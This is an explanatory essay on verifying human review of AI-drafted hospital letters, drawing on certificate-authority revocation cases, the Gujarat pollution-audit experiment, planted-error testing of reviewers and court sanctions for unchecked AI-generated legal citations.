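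Public reports add facts that are missing from the certificates. WoSign published a list of 72 certificates it had issued after a check on an unusual port. A reader replied that their own certificate was missing from the list. WoSign then admitted that its system had never recorded the port, so it could not guarantee that the list was complete. An auditor who received the list privately would have had no easy way to know that it was incomplete.

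Linters can't detect whether the checks behind a certificate were done, and this limitation matters more for reviews. Schrauger's certificate for github.com could have been perfectly formed even though WoSign had skipped a check. Software could likewise test whether an attestation has a valid signature, a registered pharmacist and a defined scope, but an attestation could pass all three tests even if the pharmacist had never read the letter.

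### The Gujarat experiment

Audits may be better if someone other than the audited company hires the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

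Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half into the new system, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit cost.
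3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to take their own readings at some plants in the old system. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some auditors had probably not measured anything.

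In the new system, auditors reported more of the actual pollution, and false reports of compliance fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. In the original study, however, only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

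#### How far it transfers

CA auditors have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and so would an auditor whom the hospital chose and paid. The pharmacists' regulator could instead collect a fee from every hospital, assign the auditors at random so that hospitals couldn't choose lenient ones, and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of their work. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of the same "race to the bottom" in AI certification and suggests removing certifiers who perform poorly.

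The experiment does not show which part of the package produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also think that some parts would fail alone; a higher fee, for example, would achieve little if the plant could still pick the auditor. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part can't count on the same results, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors or countries.

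Gujarat's regulator also had enforcement power, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits of a hospital may change little if nobody acts on them.

The largest difference is that an engineer can put an instrument into the same chimney ten days later, while a second pharmacist can recheck only the letter, not the first pharmacist's reading of it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that comes closer to what the hospital needs. Under this proposal, an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person on watch reports the change.

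### Planting errors in the queue

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software displays a message that the threat was not real. Supervisors can then see what share of the inserted threats each screener catches.

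Without such tests, an airport would have almost no data on how well its screeners detect bombs, because real bombs are rare. The experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Inserted threats make targets more common, which may help keep screeners alert.

A hospital could run a similar test on its pharmacists:

1. An outside auditor copies some real drafts and puts one error into each, such as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The auditor deposits a sealed list of these drafts before the test begins.
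2. The review software mixes them into the pharmacists' queues at random.
3. If the pharmacist corrects the error, the software records a catch.
4. If the pharmacist approves the letter, the software records a miss and stops the process before the key signs anything.

The pharmacists should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when or how often.

The share of planted doses that a pharmacist catches is an estimate of *rc*, which the earlier formula uses to calculate the share of signed letters that are still wrong. An auditor can't observe *r*, the share of letters examined, or *c*, the chance that an examination catches an error.

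### How many tests are enough

Suppose a pharmacist catches every one of *n* planted errors. If their true miss rate is *m*, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 60 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/60, or 5%. The attester can claim only that the pharmacist probably misses no more than one error in 20. Supporting a bound of 1% takes about 300 clean tests.

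Most reviewers will miss some errors, and a small test gives only a rough estimate of how many. If a pharmacist catches 18 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If 10% of the hospital's drafts contain a wrong dose, that interval means about 0.1% to 3.4% of signed letters could still be wrong. Catching 180 of 200 gives the same 90% estimate but narrows the interval to about 85% to 94%.

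An attester that publishes "90% of errors caught" should also publish the number of tests. It should set that number before testing starts, so that it can't keep testing until a reviewer has a good run, then stop and publish the score.

Detecting a pharmacist who signs without reading takes far fewer tests. A pharmacist who catches 80% of errors has only about a one in 3,000 chance of missing five planted errors in a row, while one who doesn't read will miss all five. Planted errors also expose a pharmacist who reads only a fifth of the letters. If they catch 80% of the errors in the letters they read, they would catch about 3 of 20 planted errors, compared with 16 for someone who read everything.

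An average catch rate can hide a reviewer who rubber-stamps everything. Suppose a hospital plants six errors for each of its ten pharmacists. Nine catch all six and the tenth catches none. The hospital can truthfully report that its pharmacists caught 54 of 60 errors, or 90%, so the auditor needs the results for each reviewer.

Sixty tests take a pharmacist only five hours, at five minutes per letter. If the hospital plants an error in 2% of the letters and the pharmacist reviews 96 a day, they will complete 60 tests in about six weeks.

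### How planted errors fail

#### Reviewers recognise them

A planted error measures very little if the pharmacist can spot it as a test, for example because the patient has no prescribing record or the altered dose is in a slightly different typeface. If the AI system signs every real draft, it must also sign the planted ones, because an unsigned draft would stand out. Reviewers may also warn one another when a test arrives.

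The auditor can check for this by giving a few experienced pharmacists a mixture of planted and real errors and asking which are which. If the pharmacists do much better than chance, the auditor needs more realistic planted errors.

Another AI system might also find the planted errors. A pharmacist who passed every letter to it could catch 18 of 20 errors without reading any of the letters. The test would show that errors were being caught, but not who or what was catching them. To find out, the hospital would need other evidence, such as scores from supervised sessions without access to an AI system. If the pharmacist's score dropped sharply in those sessions, the hospital would have reason to ask why.

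#### The errors are too easy

An extra zero in a dose is easy to plant and fairly easy to notice. It is harder to notice that the AI system has left out a medicine or copied a dose that was correct in last year's record.

Suppose a pharmacist catches 95% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the planted errors are easy, the pharmacist will score 84%. If 80% of the AI system's real errors are hard, the pharmacist will catch only 51% of the real errors. Running more tests with the same mix of planted errors won't correct this, because the statistical interval around the score accounts only for chance in the sample, not for a difference between the planted errors and the real ones.

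The auditor should therefore copy errors that the AI system has actually made, and replace the collection whenever the hospital switches to a new model. Even this collection will over-represent errors that somebody has already found. A second pharmacist should also reread a random sample of signed letters, as the engineers repeated readings in Gujarat. This finds real errors in the proportions in which they occur, but it is slow. If 1% of signed letters are wrong, 200 rereadings will find about two errors at best.

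The attester also has a reason to prefer easy tests, since they make its reviewers look good. This is another argument for having a centrally paid auditor design the errors and keep the hospital from seeing them in advance.

#### A planted error reaches a patient

Airport screening software inserts only a picture of a bomb into the X-ray image, so a missed test doesn't put a bomb on a plane. But if a reviewer misses a wrong dose planted in a hospital letter, the letter could leave the hospital and a doctor could act on it.

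The software should stop a planted letter when the pharmacist approves it, but it can fail, so the mail system should hold its own list of the planted letters' hashes and refuse to send any of them, even if signed. If a pharmacist changes something else in a planted letter without noticing the wrong dose, the hash will change, so each planted letter also needs a hidden identifier that survives editing. Reviewers should not be able to see either safeguard. The real patient's letter must meanwhile continue through the queue so that the test doesn't delay treatment.

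These dangers are greatest when the tester acts without permission. In 2021 researchers at the University of Minnesota revealed that they had sent deliberately faulty changes to the developers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would notice. They said they had kept the faults out of the finished software, but a senior Linux maintainer still banned contributions from the university. The hospital's managers and the regulator should both approve a test before it begins.

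#### Reviewers look only for the test

If every planted error is a wrong dose, pharmacists will learn to check the doses and skip the rest. They might then miss a letter that has all the right medicines for the wrong patient. The auditor should plant errors of every kind within the attested scope, including omissions, and vary how often they appear.

Pharmacists could also score well by rejecting too many draft letters. A pharmacist who rejects every draft catches all the planted errors but is useless as a reviewer. The auditor should count how many sound drafts each pharmacist rejects and publish that number next to the catch rate.

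Some hunting for planted errors may be useful, provided that they resemble real ones. When only 5 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, adding 20 planted errors cuts the average time between finds from about 21 hours to about four. More frequent finds give pharmacists a reason to keep reading, although nobody seems to have shown that they raise the catch rate for errors in AI-written letters. Any benefit might also end as soon as the tests do, so a hospital that wants to keep quoting its catch rate has to keep planting errors.

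## Withdrawing attestations that prove false

If planted errors reveal that a pharmacist has stopped reading, the hospital still has to deal with the letters that pharmacist has already signed, which still carry valid signatures. A CA has the same problem when it learns that a certificate is false or that somebody has stolen a website's key. It can revoke the certificate, but this protects nobody until the revocation reaches the software that relies on the certificate.

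### Why revoked certificates kept working

CAs publish certificate revocation lists (CRLs), signed files that give the serial number of each revoked certificate, the time it was revoked and sometimes the reason. A browser can download the list and look for the certificate it has just received, but this can mean a large download before a web page opens. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes and that the largest list was 76 megabytes.

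The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check the status of a single certificate instead. The CA's server returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which the browser can reuse for several days. But the browser has to wait for the reply, and the CA learns which website the person is visiting.

If a browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no reply, it can refuse to open the site (hard-fail) or open it anyway (soft-fail). *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on ImperialViolet by Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Status servers are sometimes unreachable, and hotel networks often block them until the guest has logged in. If browsers required a reply, an attacker could also take many websites offline by flooding one CA's server.

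But soft-fail gives little protection against an attacker. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes Langley's comparison of it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, the attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the website, and someone who can do that can usually block the status check too. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the certificate.

Langley made an exception for signed programs and documents. Someone can email a false document without controlling the recipient's network, so blocking the status check would take a second, much harder attack. The same reasoning applies to the hospital's letters, so a status check would be worth having even if it sometimes went unanswered.

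### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. Attackers could use it to read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. Owners of affected servers had to assume that someone had stolen the key. They needed to fix the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

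Most website owners were slow to replace and revoke certificates that the Heartbleed bug had made vulnerable. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) examined certificates from the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87%. When owners did get a new certificate, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so a thief who had its key could still use it. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing them by hand.

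Browsers would have missed many of the revocations anyway. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015 and found that no mobile browser checked for revocation. On computers, only Internet Explorer ever rejected a website's certificate because the revocation information was unavailable. Liu and colleagues describe a stalemate in which browser makers saw little reason to check for revocation because website owners rarely revoked certificates, and this lack of checking gave owners little reason to revoke them.

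### Pushed lists and shorter lifetimes

Chrome and Firefox now rely mainly on lists of revoked certificates that their makers compile and send out. Chrome's list covered 0.35% of all revocations in the study by Liu and colleagues. In 2025 it covered about 1% (35,000 of four million), according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Google had hoped to include only the revocations that mattered for security, but it usually could not tell which those were. About half of all revocations still come without a stated reason.

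Mozilla's system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the transparency logs. It has been running in desktop Firefox since version 137 and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day, compared with 300 megabytes for the CAs' full lists. A very compact filter for revoked certificates will wrongly flag some valid ones, but the logs let Mozilla find those mistakes in advance and send a second filter that corrects them. Firefox does the lookup on the user's own computer, so no CA learns which site the user is visiting, and an attacker can't stop the check by blocking a CA's reply.

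CAs are shutting down OCSP. Let's Encrypt turned off its service on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect privacy (Aas, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). Google's CA postponed the same step to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

*Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still calls revocation "rarely effective in practice". This is too pessimistic about desktop Firefox but fair about much other software, including programs that may have kept accepting eMudhra's weak certificates after browsers blocked them.

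Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when software doesn't check for revocation. Langley argued in 2014 that revocation "would take care of itself" if certificates lasted only days. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the schedule of cuts that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in April 2025. The last column below assumes that someone steals the key at a random point in the certificate's life and that no software detects a revocation.

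| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time the thief can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

From March 2029, a CA may also reuse a domain check for only 10 days, so a website that renews every month will need a new check each time. This is practical because software can do both the check and the renewal.

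### The million certificates that Let's Encrypt left in place

On 29 February 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that its software had skipped some checks of CAA records, in which domain owners name the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Let's Encrypt reused its domain checks for up to 30 days, but had to check the CAA record again if the last check was more than eight hours old. When a request included ten domains that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times. According to SecurityWeek, the bug affected 3,048,289 valid certificates, or 2.6% of the CA's total.

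Few of the certificates were likely to be dangerous. For one to be dangerous, a domain owner would have had to allow Let's Encrypt at first and forbid it within a few weeks, and then somebody would have had to request another certificate in the short time before the old check expired. In *Let's Encrypt* (2020), a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, the CA asked for an exemption from revoking them all. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exemptions. A CA has to decide for itself whether meeting the deadline would do more harm than missing it, and then justify its decision in public.

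By the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 of the certificates (56%), most of which their owners had already replaced. It gave the highest priority to 445 certificates for domains whose records, when it found the bug, forbade Let's Encrypt to issue. It left the other 1,336,893 in place, and its scans showed about 65% of those were still in use.

Let's Encrypt worried that, with so many websites broken, some visitors would search for a way around the error. The top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to switch off one of the browser's revocation checks, and visitors who did so would probably never switch it back on. Let's Encrypt also worried that others would get used to clicking past warnings and might then ignore one about a real attack.

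After the deadline, Let's Encrypt looked twice a week for affected certificates that owners had replaced, and revoked them. The number of affected certificates still valid fell to 685,234 on 27 March and 124,940 on 4 May. By 29 May all had expired or been revoked. Let's Encrypt had known that this would take no more than 83 days, because its certificates last only 90 days.

The CA concluded that most website owners cannot respond to an emergency at any hour, so faster manual work would not solve the problem. It planned a protocol that would let a CA directly tell a website's software to replace a certificate. Four years later, most of DigiCert's affected customers still had no automation.

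### DigiCert and the restraining order

An applicant can prove control of a domain by creating a subdomain whose name contains a random value from the CA. The name must begin with an underscore because some services let the public create subdomains under the service's own domain but block names that start with one. Without the underscore, a user of such a service could create the subdomain the CA asked for and get a certificate for the service's whole domain.

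In July 2024, after an outsider reported a problem, DigiCert found that one of its systems had not always added the underscore. The fault dated from a software redesign that began in 2019, and engineers had recently fixed it by accident while simplifying the process for customers. DigiCert publicly described the danger as a practically negligible chance that a random value would match an existing name. A commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker pointed out that the real risk was people creating the name on purpose.

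In the incident report *DigiCert*, Rowley (2024) counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. Many were probably sound, but DigiCert had not recorded which checks had included the underscore, so it had to revoke them all.

The Baseline Requirements give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that the domain check is unreliable. DigiCert said it did not expect to be late. It had extra reason to meet the deadline because Google had announced a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, partly for revoking certificates late. But DigiCert took about 20 hours from its first public report to identify the certificates and email customers. It counted the 24 hours from then, 22:36 UTC on 29 July. Others argued that the 24 hours had begun when DigiCert learned of the problem.

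The next day a customer, Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for US healthcare benefits, went to a federal court in Utah. It said it needed hundreds of clients to cooperate in replacing the certificates, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) asks why Alegeus had signed such contracts when it knew about the 24-hour rule.

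The court granted a temporary restraining order, which briefly stops someone from acting while a judge considers the case. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of meeting slides, summarises the arguments. Alegeus said that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that waiting would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert had caused the problem. The slides list two objections, that the rules require customers to accept immediate revocation and that the court had not received all the contract documents. The main agreement between the companies apparently did not mention revocation, but DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had also accepted terms that allowed it.

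The order covered only Alegeus, but less than an hour later, after hearing from other customers that ran critical services, DigiCert postponed the deadline for everyone to 3 August. In a second report, *DigiCert*, Rowley (2024) says the company tried to work out which customers had exceptional reasons for a delay, but the requests overwhelmed its staff. Some customers had taken the warning email for phishing, and others said they never received it. DigiCert revoked all 83,267 certificates on 3 August, about five days after emailing customers, and settled the legal dispute with Alegeus.

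Many websites kept using the revoked certificates. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* found 33,201 of the affected certificates in use on the public web on 30 July, and 26,373 on 6 August. Site owners would presumably have replaced the certificates faster if most visitors' browsers had rejected them.

### When other services depend on an attestation

Let's Encrypt could have revoked all the certificates on time, and DigiCert could have revoked all except those the court order protected. Neither did, because too much depended on the certificates. Let's Encrypt's decision is easy to defend because its fault was minor, but DigiCert delayed even though its fault could have let a stranger impersonate a website.

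Review attestations could become just as hard to withdraw. A pharmacy's software might release medicines only when a letter has a valid attestation, or an insurer might pay only for attested treatments. Withdrawing thousands of attestations would then delay medicines and payments, even though most of the letters are correct. The hospital's managers would have a strong reason to decide that the pharmacist had probably read most of the letters.

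The doctor's software should therefore distinguish between a letter that never had an attestation and one whose attestation has been withdrawn. It can block the first, because the hospital can review it and send it again. It should keep the second readable, with a prominent warning, because the doctor may need the letter to treat the patient.

The hospital also needs every contract, including any master agreement, to give it the right to withdraw attestations immediately. Ladd (2024), in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, could not imagine a court order stopping a financial auditor from qualifying an opinion it had already given, even though the consequences for the audited company could be far worse. An attester should aim for the same independence.

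A second review can reduce how much has to be withdrawn. After the DigiCert incident, a member of the Chrome team suggested that a CA could check each domain by several methods. If one method later proved faulty, the others could still support the certificate. Similarly, if two pharmacists had separately checked a letter, the hospital could withdraw one attestation and leave the other. This works only if each pharmacist signed their own statement, because a single statement that "our pharmacists reviewed this letter" would have to be withdrawn if either review proved false.

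Rehearsals help too. CAs must now have a mass revocation plan and test it every year, under a rule that the CA/Browser Forum (2025) adopted from Mozilla. In *MRSP 3.0*, Wilson (2024) had proposed a draft rule requiring each CA to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days as a yearly test. One participant called this "Harsh, but doable". However, a plan does not guarantee timely revocation. In 2025, the CA SHECA was late in an incident that affected 6,920 certificates, although it reported that it was following its mass revocation plan.

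### Withdrawing 36,000 reviews

Suppose a pharmacist signs 400 letters a day, each attesting that they compared the doses with the patient's record. The hospital then discovers from the prescribing system's receipts that the pharmacist has not opened any patient's record for 90 working days. All 36,000 attestations from that period are false.

If 5% of the drafts contained a wrong dose, about 1,800 of the letters are wrong. A pharmacist who caught 80% of the errors would have stopped 1,440 of them. The period is about four months, so some patients may have been taking the wrong dose since the summer. Their doctors have copied the doses into patient records, and other doctors may have copied them from there.

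The hospital should revoke the pharmacist's signing certificate at once to prevent further false attestations. But the revocation should not void the careful reviews from before the 90 days. With trustworthy timestamps, the hospital can withdraw everything the pharmacist signed between two dates and leave the rest valid.

A signature package that stores proof of its own validity, like the one Sokolov proposes, complicates withdrawal. It shows that the pharmacist's certificate was valid when they signed, which remains true after the withdrawal, so anyone who verifies the package offline would still get a positive result.

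The hospital has four main ways to limit the harm:

| Method | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends old attestations without anyone having to act | Decisions that doctors made before the expiry date |
| Status check at the moment of use | Warns a doctor who opens a letter after the withdrawal | Printed copies, and doctors who have already acted |
| Notice to known recipients | Reaches doctors who have already acted | People who received the letter from someone else |
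| Repeat review by risk | Finds wrong doses | Errors in letters that nobody has reread yet |

#### Expiry

Short lifetimes work for website certificates because software can recheck a domain's ownership in seconds. The domain may have changed owners since the last check, so checking again produces new information.

The passage of 47 days does not change whether the pharmacist compared the doses on 3 December. Software could renew the attestation automatically, but it would only repeat the old claim with a later date. For the renewal to be meaningful, someone would have to read the letter again. At five minutes each, rereading 1,000 letters would take 83 hours, and doing so every 47 days would take almost 650 hours a year.

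Expiry would also have helped little in this case. With a 47-day limit, many of the 36,000 attestations would have lapsed before the hospital discovered the problem, but most doctors would have acted on those letters months earlier. Other pharmacists' careful reviews would have lapsed too.

Some related claims should expire quickly, though. The pharmacist's signing certificate could last a few weeks, and the hospital's software could check the professional register before each renewal. The letter could also state the date of its medicine list, because a correct list goes out of date when a doctor changes the treatment.

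This difference also affects how long the hospital must keep its withdrawal records. A CA may remove a certificate from its revocation list after the certificate expires, as *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) notes, because browsers will reject it anyway. The hospital has to keep each record for as long as anyone may use the letter, which could be the rest of the patient's life.

#### Checks at the moment of use

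A browser checks a certificate whenever someone visits the website, so revoking it can protect every later visit. But a doctor may read a hospital letter once, change a prescription and never open the letter again. If doctors usually act within a week, only the letters from the last five working days, 2,000 of the 36,000, still need action when the hospital withdraws the attestations. A status check could prevent harm from those, but it would come too late for most of the other 34,000.

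Checking for withdrawn attestations would still take few resources. An OCSP-style service, which doctors would query about each letter, would reveal to the hospital which doctor was reading which letter, so it is better to send every practice a list of withdrawn attestations. The hashes of 36,000 letters take up about 1.2 megabytes, which every practice could download overnight. The pharmacists' regulator or the log's operator should publish the list, because the hospital may want to delay bad news about its own work.

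The scheme should require a reason for each entry, a field often left blank for certificates. A doctor needs to verify the doses if the reason is "The pharmacist did not check this letter", but call the patient if it is "The dose of this medicine is wrong". If the software shows the same red warning for both, doctors will see it on about 19 correct letters for every wrong one and may start to ignore it, as Let's Encrypt feared web users would.

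#### Notice to recipients

The hospital knows which doctors it sent each letter to, so it can contact them directly. DigiCert's experience suggests that an email to each practice would not be enough. A signed message inside the software that doctors already use would look less like phishing. The hospital could also see which practices had opened it and telephone the others. Sending each practice one list of its affected patients would be better than sending 36,000 separate warnings.

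The hospital cannot know about every copy, but it can ask each practice to forward the notice to anyone it sent the letter to, such as a specialist or a care home. Copies that keep the original attestation are easier to catch than a dose retyped into another record, because their hash will match an entry on the pushed list and the retyped dose has no hash.

#### Repeat review

Rereading 36,000 letters at five minutes each takes 3,000 hours, or about 37 working days for ten pharmacists, so the order matters. Let's Encrypt used its records to pick out the 445 riskiest certificates among three million, and the hospital could do the same with its prescribing data. Letters that list insulin, blood thinners or other medicines with a narrow margin for error should come first, particularly if the patient is still taking them.

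If a tenth of the letters fall into this group, ten pharmacists can reread those 3,600 in under four days. With the same error rate and catch rate as before, they would find about 144 of the 180 wrong doses. Software could also compare all 36,000 letters with the prescribing records on the first day and move any mismatches to the front of the queue. The comparison cannot replace the rereading, because it will miss cases where the record is wrong or has changed since.

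A pharmacist who rereads a letter should sign and date a new attestation, and the old one should stay withdrawn. The doctor can then see that nobody had checked the doses during the months in between. If the patient became ill in that time, the doctor has a reason to look at the medicines again.

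## Penalising false attestations and removing attesters from trust

Rereading the 36,000 letters would repair some of the damage, but the hospital that let one pharmacist sign 400 letters a day could still sign new ones. Browser makers can stop accepting certificates from a CA they no longer trust, usually after following a public procedure.

### From incident report to removal

1. A CA that learns of a fault posts a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker. The first version is due within 72 hours.
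2. Anyone can question the report, and the CA has to answer in public.
3. If faults pile up, the root programme asks for a remediation plan with measurable targets.
4. If the plan fails to convince, the root programme sets a date. Browsers reject whatever the CA issues after that date but accept its older certificates until they expire.
5. Once the older certificates have expired, the root programme can remove the CA's root without breaking any website.

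Few incidents go past the second step. Mozilla (2024) counted 136 open incidents across many CAs between 1 January and 20 May 2024. Browser makers skip most of the steps in an emergency, as when they blocked eMudhra's weak certificates within days.

When Chrome stops trusting certificates a CA issues after a cutoff date, it dates each certificate by its earliest transparency log timestamp, so the CA can't evade the cutoff by backdating certificates, a practice WoSign had used. A review scheme could use its own log to date attestations in the same way.

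### Entrust

Entrust was one of the oldest CAs. In March 2024, after an outsider alerted it, Entrust discovered that about 26,668 of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its practice statement. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* reports that Entrust kept issuing the faulty certificates and decided not to revoke the existing ones. The company argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link harmed nobody's security and that replacing the certificates would disrupt customers. It also proposed changing the rule.

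After heavy public criticism, Entrust agreed to revoke the certificates. It should have done so within five days, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55% of them. In a separate incident with 1,176 faulty certificates, it had revoked 26%. Some of its incident reports were also late. Entrust explained that the few people with authority to confirm incidents and order revocations also had to write the reports and answer the public's questions.

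Mozilla thought the original faults were "relatively minor" and Entrust's response was much worse. Entrust had handled two incidents badly in 2020 and had then made seven promises, including that it would never again decide not to revoke certificates, would plan to meet the deadlines, and would encourage customers to automate renewals. Mozilla now asked for a full report by 7 June, including an account of how Entrust had kept those promises.

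Readers on Mozilla's mailing list criticised the report in detail. Mike Shaver showed that several of its commitments nearly repeated those of 2020. Entrust had already marked one improvement, a new "change control board", as complete, but did not say what the board would decide. Others complained that Entrust charged customers extra for the automation it had promised to encourage.

On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reported that Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers the events had "no security implications". Wilkinson may have been right about the certificates, but Google's complaint was that Entrust did not do what it said it would do, which is almost all that customers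 pay a CA for.

Mozilla set its own date a month later. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that the new commitments were "not meaningfully different" from the ones Entrust had broken. Apple also acted against Entrust.

Before Mozilla announced its decision, Entrust had agreed to check applicants for another CA, SSL.com. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would do the domain checks, issue and revoke the certificates, and answer for any incident. In January 2025, Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo (Entrust, 2025). The transfer finished that September.

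An excluded review firm could likewise return as a subcontractor. The hospital's regulator could allow this on similar terms, requiring another attester to do the essential checks and take responsibility for them. But an attester can't easily repeat every review the firm claims to have done.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Chrome would reject their certificates if the earliest log timestamp was later than 31 July. Certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet were among those affected, so a government connection did not exempt an authority.

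Google gave nearly the same reasons as it had for Entrust: a pattern of failures and unmet commitments. The announcement named no incidents, so anyone who wanted to judge the decision had to go through the bug tracker. A regulator that removes an attester should list the incidents it relied on, so that other attesters know what to avoid and the removed attester can contest the facts.

### The power of a few browser makers

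DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, notes that large browser vendors, especially Google, make most decisions about removing CAs from trust. Google also runs a CA, so it can shut competing CAs out of Chrome. Google's test is whether a CA brings Chrome's users more value than risk, which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

Participants on the mailing list argued about this during the Entrust case. One warned that Mozilla would be "fiddling with the market" if it told CAs what to charge for, and said that unhappy customers could leave. Shaver replied that a CA's main responsibility is to web users, not to its customers. Shaver has the better argument, because a customer who doesn't mind late revocations has no reason to leave, and the people at risk are the visitors to that customer's website.

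Browser makers face some checks. The incident reports and most of the questioning are public, Mozilla reached its decision separately from Google, and companies can override Chrome's decision on their own computers. But none of these is an independent appeal, which an attester facing the loss of its business should have.

Large CAs seem to get more time. Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock had two months' notice and Entrust had four and a half. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, kept some of its old certificates working in Chrome until October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal. The cases differ in more than size, because Chrome could not yet use log timestamps to spare older certificates when it dealt with Symantec, so its schedule had to cover those as well. But Google's test also favours larger CAs, since a CA with more websites brings users more value.

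Distrusting one certificate authority can make another harder to distrust, because the customers have to move to one that is still trusted. Sectigo (2025) said that buying Entrust's business doubled its business with large organisations. Browser makers will find it harder to drop Sectigo as a result.

A set date also affects more software than expected. Many other programs use Mozilla's list of roots, and Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that the decision would affect them too.

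For reviews, it is not enough to reject only attestations made after a set date. Browsers could safely accept Entrust's older certificates because nobody seriously doubted whom they identified, and the last of them would expire within 398 days. If an attester's reviewers were not reading the letters, its old letters are as doubtful as its new ones, and doctors may use them for decades, so the older attestations need to be withdrawn too.

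### How courts punish unchecked AI text

Courts have punished many people for vouching for AI text they had not checked. A lawyer who presents a brief to a US federal trial court certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. If the brief cites a case that an AI system invented, the certification is probably false.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, collects court decisions about such material from around the world. His collection held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

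Many of these decisions contain only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the collection in October and found 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. People representing themselves accounted for 885 US entries, and professional bodies cannot discipline them.

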